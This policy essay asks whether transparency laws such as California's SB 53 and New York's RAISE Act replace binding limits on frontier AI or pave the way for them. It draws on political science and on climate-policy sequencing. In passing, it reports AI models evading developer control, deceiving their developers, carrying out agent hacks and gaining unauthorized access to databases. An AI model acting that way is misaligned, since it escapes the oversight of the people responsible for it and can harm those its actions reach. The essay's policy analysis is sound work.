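# Do transparency-first AI laws take the place of binding limits, or prepare the way for them?

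## What transparency-first AI laws require and what they leave out

Transparency-first AI laws require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to publish safety plans, assess their models for severe risks and report serious incidents. They do not set any outside standard that a model or a company must meet. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

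People who want stricter regulation disagree about whether transparency-first laws will take the place of binding limits or prepare the way for them. Binding limits are legal rules that forbid, cap or condition what a developer may do.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is the developer's published plan for finding and reducing severe risks. It typically names a dangerous capability (say, guiding a novice through making a pathogen), a test for it, and the safeguards the company promises to have ready if the test shows that a model has it. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). An incident report is a notice to a public authority that something has gone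 wrong with a model. An outside evaluation is a test by people who do not work for the developer, such as a government institute or a nonprofit laboratory.

### The duties in SB 53

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and carries most of the duties. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, put the number of companies in that class at about five to eight.

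The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

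| What the developer must provide | Which developers | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | The public, on its website | Yearly review; revised text within 30 days of a material change |
| Basic facts about a new model (intended uses, restrictions, release date) | All frontier developers | The public | At or before release |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large | The public | At or before release |
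| Summary of any assessment of risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

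The law centres on the framework, which must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and risks from internal use. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. It may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details if it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

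Incident reporting under California's SB 53 covers less than the name suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in by an AI agent that hurts nobody and does a few million dollars of damage would usually not qualify. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover just such a case at OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake. The gap stems from a late amendment, listed in a September 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025),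 that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a summary with names removed, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

Employees are the other channel for information. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The term "covered employee" includes only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical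 safety incidents. The late amendments removed contractors, and the committee noted that outside testers and auditors therefore get no protection from these provisions. Winshell's (2025) headline, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is somewhat strong, since the state's older and more general whistleblower statute still covers other employees who report violations.

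The penalty clause of *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, applies only to large frontier developers. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but face no fine under this clause for ignoring them.

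### What is missing

The statute sets no maximum acceptable level of risk. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company that sets its danger thresholds high, or that discloses that it uses no outside evaluators, appears to comply.

SB 53 also imposes no free-standing duty to reduce a risk once the developer has found it. The legislature comes close to conceding this in its findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But the law does require developers to comply with their own frameworks, so calling it "just transparency" understates it. A promise to withhold a dangerous model becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, so the law's force depends on how much developers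 have promised.

The companies had promised fairly little when the law passed. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Low scores alone would not show much, since the benchmark is demanding for a young industry and measures the documents rather than company practice. The wording matters more, because most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. It is hard to see how the Attorney General would prove that a company broke a promise to consider something, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

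SB 53 also gives no one the job of systematically checking compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but late amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* lists among the law's main gaps the lack of an audit mandate, a dedicated regulator and a requirement that models can be shut down. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not task it with inspecting developers or testing their models. Enforcement therefore depends on published documents, companies' reports about themselves and employees who speak up.

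Finally, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no authority has to approve the change, and the justification need not list what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers' own accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while describing the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

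The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments that the frameworks gained, and AI models did much of the coding under a single author, with no independent human coder. Still, the direction of the finding held up under several re-codings, and it fits the incentives. Zhu found no drop in unexplained changes after SB 53 took effect, but the comparison covers only three revisions before that date and five after, so it is almost no evidence either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws affect risk management or actual harm.

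### A severe risk found before release

Suppose a large developer is three weeks from launching a model. Its tests show that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that a moderately persistent user can get past the safeguards.

Under SB 53, whether the developer can release the model depends on its own framework. If the framework bars releasing such a model without working safeguards, doing so is a violation and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but SB 53 itself provides no court order to stop the launch. The framework may instead leave the decision to management. If the framework would block the release, the company can amend it and publish the new text with a reason within 30 days.

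The finding does not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has suffered harm and no model has deceived its developer, so the 15-day reporting deadline does not apply. If the company also uses the model internally and has assessed the risk of doing so, the Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary in the next quarterly batch. A safety employee may warn the Attorney General, who can pass the warning to the governor or the legislature. By launch day, the company must publish a release report that summarizes the assessment and its results, subject to redactions. The public may therefore learn of the danger on the day the model is released. If the company shelves the model, it owes no release report, and outsiders may never learn what the tests found. A developer that has a permissive framework, follows it and describes the results honestly can release the model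 without breaching SB 53.

The same company would have faced a release ban under the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in much the same ways as under California's law. Before launch, the company would have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for others to repeat them. If the safeguards failed, it would have had to hold the model back, repair them and test again until the remaining risk was no longer unreasonable. Rewriting its safety plan would not have helped, because the statute set the standard.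 If the company launched anyway, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could have asked a court for an injunction. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model beyond development and testing, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included use.

A ban of this kind also has weaknesses, since the developer still runs the tests and makes the first judgment about what is "unreasonable", and no official has to approve the model before launch. But a court can overrule the developer on whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 imposes legally enforceable process duties to write a plan, follow it, disclose and report. Unlike a binding limit, none of these duties determines whether a developer may release a dangerous model.

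The enacted version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban. It requires essentially the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53, but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and is funded by charges on developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement identifying themselves and their main owners. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

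### Two rival predictions

The substitution claim is that passing a law like SB 53 makes a state less likely to adopt binding limits, such as a release ban, or makes it adopt them later than it otherwise would have. Another version of the claim is that any limits the state does adopt will be weaker, because lawmakers will start from the thresholds and promises that developers wrote for themselves.

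If transparency laws lay the groundwork for binding limits, they should make those limits more likely, earlier or better made. Brookings argues that disclosure "can create the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need". On this view, several years of published tests and incident reports should let lawmakers set a threshold from evidence, and give an agency the staff to enforce it.

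The two claims contradict each other on how likely binding limits are and when they would come. They can both be partly right about the quality of those limits, since a limit might come late and be better because of the delay. Both claims also depend on what would have happened without the transparency law, which nobody can observe. California legislators introduced stricter bills in December 2026, two of which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *RTFB*. These bills fit either claim, because choosing between the claims requires knowing whether such bills would have come sooner, or at all, if SB 53 had never passed.

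## The case that reporting takes the place of limits

SB 53 could make a release ban less likely even if it produces honest, informative reports. People who think transparency laws take the place of limits describe three ways this could happen. The law may reassure the public and its representatives, which would reduce pressure for anything stricter. It may use up the short period in which a legislature is willing to act on AI. And drafting, passing and running it may take time and money that legislators, advocates and funders would otherwise have put into limits. Any of these could happen without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

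### Reassurance

The idea that a law can satisfy people without protecting them owes much to the political scientist Murray Edelman. In the middle of the twentieth century, studies of business regulation kept finding that statutes meant to protect consumers did little for them, yet consumers rarely protested. This was usually attributed to apathy, but Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, suggested that many of these people had got something they wanted. He distinguished an interest in resources, such as goods or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols which suggest that someone has dealt with a threat. A small, organized industry follows the details of regulation and pursues the resources. The public is large and unorganized, knows little of the details, and may be content with the symbol and so not protest, which Edelman called "quiescence".

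His 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, made a stronger claim than substitution. In passages that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), Edelman wrote that antitrust law, utility regulation and banking controls may serve most voters as "reassurances that threats in the economic environment are under control". Where they do, organized groups can take more than they could have without the laws. Applied to AI, this would mean that a weak law leaves developers freer than no law, because public alarm would otherwise have held them back.

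In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) gave the example of private gas and electricity companies. If they raised their rates every year or two with no pretence of supervision, customers would protest and demand public ownership or tight regulation, but few people complain when a state commission approves the same increases. Edelman thought this happens when the public is anxious about a threat and the policy's effects are too ambiguous for most people to judge. Frontier AI seems to fit, since hardly anyone outside the industry can tell whether a danger threshold in a published framework is safe. The argument doesn't require bad faith, because Edelman held that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. A bill sponsor's sincerity is therefore no evidence against the argument.

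The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute makes a similar argument about technology companies in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021). She argues that transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook drew attention away from the companies' power and toward small matters of procedure. She calls the underlying habit "procedural fetishism", an excessive faith that transparency and due process can restrain the powerful. One of her examples is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews individual decisions but leaves the company's overarching policies alone. People then argue about how openly Facebook applies its policies instead of whether it should have them.

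In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute comes closest to claiming that reporting takes the place of limits when she criticizes the US Federal Trade Commission for audits in which companies show compliance by completing checklists. She writes that this sort of regulation "limits pressure for stricter laws by convincing citizens and institutions" that they already have enough protection. She grants that procedural safeguards are valuable for making automated decisions accurate and fair, but she objects to relying on them alone.

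Zalnieriute's evidence that pressure for stricter laws actually falls is weak. She cites a review of 26 studies, none of which found that European or American privacy laws had meaningfully improved people's privacy. That is a serious criticism of the laws, but it does not show that stricter ones would otherwise have passed. Her concept of procedural fetishism is also very broad. She applies it to the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright, partly because the Act does not deal with the mining, energy use and labour behind AI systems. If a law containing prohibitions can qualify, it is hard to know what would count against her thesis.

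Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* applies the reassurance argument to SB 53, saying that a law built this way would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, "but it would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". The essay gives two reasons why California chose disclosure. First, frontier developers are rich and influential, and reporting duties take up some executive attention without threatening their business. Second, policymakers inherited from securities and environmental law the theory that publishing information disciplines companies through customers, investors and reputation.

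To show that the theory is unreliable, a Stanford Law School essay points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These cases show disclosure failing to solve a problem, but the substitution claim requires evidence that disclosure gets in the way of a better solution. The financial example is some evidence against this, because Congress responded to the crash with the Dodd-Frank Act, which restricted what banks may do. The essay also concedes that disclosure has allowed governments to act where stricter intervention "would have been politically impossible", and it calls SB 53 "a start, but not the destination". It makes a good case that the law is too weak, but gives much less support for the claim that the law is an obstacle to stricter rules.

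*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how disclosure rules can promise more than they deliver. It examines rules such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. An outsider cannot find out by questioning a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer accurately reported what it paid its data workers. A reader of the summary may therefore feel protected by a statement that nobody can check. Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to say what each disclosure is for, require enough information to serve that purpose, and fund enforcement. They do not conclude that something else should replace disclosure.

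If transparency laws reduce support for limits by reassuring people, people who know about SB 53 should be less supportive of a release ban than similar people who do not, which experiments can test directly. We would also expect legislators to cite the existing law when they vote against stricter bills. If support for limits held steady or rose after a transparency law passed, that would be evidence against this explanation, especially if the support came from people who backed the law.

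Edelman's work contains some evidence of this second kind. He observed that politicians still win votes by promising to strengthen regulatory laws, which would be odd if the laws had made the public stop paying attention. He also named the air and water pollution laws of his time as examples of false reassurance, but any reassurance they gave did not last, since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1977 and again in 1990.

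Industry opposition is a poor test of whether a law is more than symbolic. In 2010, Kling used Edelman's theory to argue that Elizabeth Warren's role in the new consumer finance agency would placate the public while banks carried on as before. One reader replied that banks would hardly be fighting an empty symbol, and another suggested that they might only be pretending to fight. Lobbying against SB 53 could be read in the same two ways.

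It also matters whether reporting reassures the public or legislators. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda in Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. If public discussion of safety has as little influence as discussion of ethics, reassuring the public would change little, and it would matter more whether legislators felt reassured.

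### The closing policy window

A law could also displace limits without persuading anyone that the danger has passed. Lawmakers would only have to move on to something else.

The standard account of how this happens comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently. As Signé explains them, the problem stream is the recognition that something needs a government response, often after a crisis. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts and officials have worked out. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A new law becomes possible when the three come together in a brief "policy window". *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes Kingdon as writing that participants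 who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

Policy windows can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, or no single proposal wins out. But Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, in its summary of Kingdon, first lists the possibility that the problem has "seemingly" been fixed. The word "seemingly" matters because officials can feel that they have dealt with a subject once they pass a law on it, even if it is doubtful that the law solved anything, and then move on to the next one.

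Suppose an AI system contributes to a serious accident, and a legislature considers two bills, one requiring safety reports and the other banning the release of models that fail a test. The reporting bill offends fewer people and passes. When advocates return the next year with the ban, members reasonably reply that they want to see the first reports before doing more. Under SB 53, that would mean waiting more than a year after the signing for the first annual summary of incidents. By then the accident is old news, some of the members have left, and housing or wildfires fill the calendar, so the ban stalls even though no one believes the problem is solved.

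The delay could become permanent if the first law settles how people define the problem of AI. Signé describes the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the officials deciding it. Policy in such areas can stay much the same for decades. A regime in which developers write frameworks and a state office reads their reports might become a policy monopoly, with everyone involved used to treating frontier AI as a matter of good documentation.

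But Kingdon's theory does not by itself favour the substitution claim. If no ban could have passed during the window, the reporting law did not take a ban's place, because the alternative was no law at all. More than one window can also open. Signé also reports that advocates use "salami tactics", cutting a large reform into slices that legislators can accept one at a time. In a related technique, lawmakers commit themselves to each step before the full extent of the change is politically visible. A reporting duty could be a first slice. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that a crisis is more likely to open a window when its causes are clear and organized groups are ready to use it. A public record of earlier incidents would presumably help with both.

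Another difficulty is that policy windows are much easier to identify in hindsight. Critics have long asked whether Kingdon's framework produces testable hypotheses or only a vocabulary for describing what happened. An advocate can attribute any success to an open window and any defeat to a closed one. Later researchers have proposed measuring the width and duration of windows, which would help if they fixed the measures in advance.

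A reasonable test for AI laws would compare states that passed a transparency law with similar states that did not. If passing such a law closes off the opportunity for binding limits, as the substitution claim requires, the first group should hold fewer hearings and consider fewer serious bills on binding limits in the following sessions, and its legislators should be asking to wait for the reports. Strict bills that win committee votes soon after a transparency law would count against the claim. The introduction of a bill, as in California in December 2026, is weak evidence because a single member can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing.

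### Diverted effort

The simplest argument that reporting takes the place of limits is that time and money are scarce. Legislators can take up only a few subjects in a session, and the time and money that advocates and donors put into reporting rules can't go to something else. In AI policy, this argument was first made about evaluations of models for dangerous capabilities. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, an early statement of the worry, compared much of the work on these evaluations to the reasoning "Something must be done. This is something."

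The sharpest version of this case comes from Gabriel Alfour, who devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to brief lawmakers on the danger that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of this danger, but that policy organizations act as if these people had already heard the case and needed careful persuasion. The organizations therefore worry about respectability and avoid stating the danger bluntly, in Alfour's view. In a companion essay, Alfour applies this argument to evaluation organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and concludes that their work does harm.

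The argument is that finding a model dangerous makes nobody safer unless someone then has to act. Apollo's published account of how its work will reduce risk assumes this, since it relies on future regulations that require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that these regulations do not exist and that people who care about catastrophic risk ought to be campaigning for them. Instead, in Alfour's view, evaluation has become the favoured career for anyone who wants to work between technical research and policy, so the field draws in people and funds that could have secured the rules it depends on.

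Alfour also objects that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is. Alfour therefore thinks developers should have to show that their research is safe before continuing. Under the evaluators' approach, development goes ahead unless an outsider can show that a particular model is dangerous. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an earlier forum post, also complained that a model could pass as safe by default because a testing team had failed to find evidence that it was dangerous. The UK institute itself cautions that its tests do not certify any system as safe.

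The last part of the case is that evaluators are not independent enough of developers. Developers decide which outsiders may test a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive has said in an interview that METR did its early work under nondisclosure agreements and had no formal authority to alert anyone about a worrying result. Staff also move between evaluators and developers. According to Alfour, evaluators therefore avoid public criticism, and outsiders take their silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. In this argument, reporting takes the place of limits by reassuring people as well as by diverting effort.

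Readers of the essay objected at once. One pointed out that any binding law needs enforcement, and that a legislature can act more easily if competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to require cooperation with them. Another described a chicken-and-egg problem: lawmakers struggle to pass a rule when nobody has worked out the technical details, and creating a powerful agency to fill them in later takes more political will. This answers Alfour directly, because it makes the absence of regulation a reason to do evaluations first.

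A third critic denied that regulation was absent, citing laws including the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. The critic also used the history of American drug regulation to argue that strict rules grow out of weaker ones. In 1962, after a disaster alarmed the public, Congress built on earlier laws to greatly strengthen the Food and Drug Administration and require manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it. The critic added that evaluators never moved the burden of proof. It was on the public from the start, because in common-law countries a new technology is legal until someone persuades lawmakers otherwise.

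Alfour answered this critic only on two side issues, a start-up that some of Apollo's founders had joined and the movement of staff between organizations. Alfour did not answer the claim that evaluators had helped to pass laws, though it is less damaging than it looks. If evaluators helped to pass transparency laws such as SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a supporter of the substitution claim could reply that those laws are the problem, because they take the place of binding limits. The critic gave no example of an evaluator's work changing a vote.

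One reader sympathetic to Alfour thought the essay overstated its case, but added that an evaluator who truthfully tells a busy official that a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe may leave that official not worried enough about future models.

Several of Alfour's premises are matters of fact:

- **No regulation demands outside audits or action after a bad result.** Anyone can check this by reading the laws. It is right about audits under SB 53, but only partly right about action, because a developer must follow whatever its own framework promises. As a general statement it is too sweeping. Another reader noted that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks.
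- **No outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.** The record of past releases can confirm or refute this, although private negotiations may leave little trace.
- **Evaluators depend on developers for access and share staff with them.** Contracts, public statements and employment histories bear on this. They would show dependence, though, and it takes further evidence to show that dependence changed what an evaluator said.
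- **Evaluators avoid the subject of extinction.** Alfour searched their websites for the word and found no results for the UK institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. The search is easy to repeat but proves little. METR's mission statement, for instance, speaks of "global catastrophe".

Records can't settle where the burden of proof ought to lie, because that is a question of values. But the central charge, that evaluations took effort away from binding limits, is a causal claim about what people would otherwise have done, and grant records and staff histories could provide some evidence about it. The charge would gain support if funders cut their spending on campaigns for limits as they spent more on evaluations and reporting rules, or if advocates dropped stricter bills to work on SB 53. It would lose support if spending on both grew together, or if most of the money for evaluations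 came from donors who would never have paid for a campaign to ban anything. The charge is more plausible for legislators than for donors, because donors can increase their budgets, while legislators have limited time in each session.

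## The case that reporting prepares the way for limits

A legislature that wants to stop companies from releasing dangerous models has to decide which dangers count, how to measure them, what result is too dangerous and who will check. In 2025 nobody had settled answers to these questions. Defenders of reporting laws say that a ban written then would have been partly guesswork, and that laws like SB 53 produce the answers and officials who know how to use them.

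In California, this view comes mostly from a group of experts whom Governor Newsom convened in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions the following June and took no position on any particular bill. Three weeks later, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would now include reporting duties based on the group's recommendations.

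A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defended it as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The two reports mostly agree, but this is weak corroboration because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's group, also worked on the second.

### Evidence for a standard

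Both reports start from an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early, on limited evidence, may entrench a rule that does not work, but those who wait may act too late if models' capabilities jump suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour rules that generate evidence, such as requirements for published safety practices, access for outside testers and incident reports. They argue that knowing how developers manage risk helps a government judge whether it must intervene further to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

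Suppose five developers each publish, over two years, the test they use to decide whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the results, and the safeguards they added. A regulator could then see which tests gave early warning and which safeguards outsiders broke within a week, and could base a release standard on the ones that worked. Without those reports, the regulator would have to copy one company's threshold or invent its own. Much was still undisclosed in a 2024 index of 14 major developers, which the California group relied on. The average score was 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

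Incident reports are supposed to work the same way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that the reports are consistent, and widening it as officials learn. Their precedent is California's data breach notification law, which the legislature has amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. Those amendments widened the duty to notify, so the law is a fair precedent for improving a reporting law, but it does not show notification leading to a limit on what companies may do.

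The evidence also has to be the right kind. A release ban is meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so the most useful reports would describe near misses, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most of those. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers note that models have since gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, opponents of limits could cite the small number of reports as evidence that limits aren't needed. Companies may also fail to report what the law does cover. The California group acknowledged low compliance with some other mandatory reporting rules, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines.

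### Officials, definitions and auditors

A state needs staff to read the reports it requires. The California group cited an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though the group thought the benefits would probably be far greater. Defenders of reporting see this expense as partly an investment, because an office that has spent three years reading safety frameworks can tell legislators which promises are meaningful and could run a licensing or testing rule without starting from scratch. One small sign of this is that Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at Oxford, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

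One hire is not enough to make an agency a regulator. In Nebhnani's *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy says that SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether state agencies are equipped to evaluate what they receive. The Carnegie analysis says the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but this overstates the law, which provides for no inspections.

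The legal text may be a more dependable basis for later limits. SB 53 already defines a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a safety framework. A later bill can keep those definitions and change what the developer must do, from describing its safeguards to holding back a model whose safeguards fail. The change could be short, since the release ban in New York's original RAISE Act was essentially one sentence that relied on a page of definitions. Mowshowitz describes one of California's December 2026 bills as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

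Stricter rules also need organized supporters, and the growing auditing industry could provide some. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that Newsom had signed one law setting standards for organizations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. The same month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. People who test models for a living benefit from laws that require testing, and they have the means to lobby for them every year.

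SB 53 requires no audits, so it is unclear how much it contributed to this. Evaluators would also gain more from some limits than from others. A law that forbids release until a model passes an independent test would bring them a great deal more work than a moratorium on training larger models. Johnson also notes the trade's conflicts of interest. Evaluators paid by developers would probably not campaign hard for rules that left them with fewer models to test.

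Some developers might also support stricter rules. Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as writing the industry's voluntary commitments into law so that companies compete on equal terms. A company that already tests carefully pays for testing that its less careful rivals skip, and a binding standard would make those rivals pay for it too. The careful company therefore has a reason to support a standard it already meets, but not one that would stop its own next release.

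### A record of broken promises

Critics can hold a company to a framework it has published. Bommasani and colleagues expect companies to compete on safety when they disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because departures from good practice will be apparent and may attract scrutiny. Zhu counted how often developers weakened their commitments, which was possible only because successive versions were public. A legislator who wants a release ban could use such a count to argue that companies abandon voluntary limits that become inconvenient, which is a better argument than general suspicion of the industry.

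A record of this sort can also discourage promises. Because SB 53 makes the framework enforceable, a developer's lawyers have a strong reason to replace "will" with "may consider". Critics would then have fewer broken promises to point to, and lawmakers would have less to build a standard on. Defenders can reply that vague wording is itself evidence that companies will not bind themselves. That is true, but the evidence will lead to limits only if the legislature cares about it.

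### Policy sequencing in climate politics

The best-developed theory of how weak measures lead to strict ones comes from research on climate policy. Economists have long favoured a price on carbon emissions, but governments mostly began with subsidies and technology standards, and some political scientists came to think starting with these had advantages.

A carbon price puts heavy costs on a few industries, which organize against it, while its benefits are spread so widely that few people organize in favour. A subsidy for wind or solar power instead creates companies and investors with money at stake in climate policy. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues argued that these companies later help to pass stricter rules that penalize polluters. In *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (2017), Meckling and other colleagues found that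 California and the European Union had followed this sequence. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes what Kelsey calls a "green spiral", in which a growing clean energy industry supports more ambitious policy, which makes the industry grow further.

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) develops this into a more general model. The working paper behind it, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), sorts the barriers to strict policy into four kinds: high costs, opposition from powerful groups (or a lack of organized supporters), weak institutions, and the fear that other places will free-ride. Each barrier caps how strict a policy can be, and the lowest cap determines the strictest policy that can pass.

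Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, costs would allow a 6, politics a 3, institutions a 5 and free-riding a 7. The legislature can pass only a 3. If a first policy wins enough allies to raise the political cap to 8, the legislature can go up to 5, the institutional cap. If the first policy instead trains officials and raises the institutional cap to 9, the limit stays at 3 because the political cap hasn't changed. A planner should therefore choose the first measure by asking what would block the stricter one, which is how Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018) summarizes the approach.

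In Germany, one of the main examples, solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. Guaranteed payments created a protected market in which manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, although global markets later drove much of the fall in costs. The payments also built up a group of manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which had resisted renewable energy. In California, renewable energy companies and some utilities helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

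### Disclosure compared with subsidies

SB 53 does little of what those subsidies did. It may somewhat reduce the cost of complying with a later limit, since developers will already have testing teams and paperwork. But the largest cost of a release ban is the lost revenue from a model the company cannot sell, and disclosure doesn't reduce that loss. Publishing a framework also doesn't create an industry that would profit from stricter rules. Evaluators are the closest to such an industry, but theirs is a small trade that depends on the companies it would help regulate.

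The case is mixed on free-riding. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53, which may ease the worry that developers will favour laxer states. Pahle and colleagues call this kind of spread "ratcheting out" and distinguish it from ratcheting up, because a policy can cover more places without becoming stricter in any of them.

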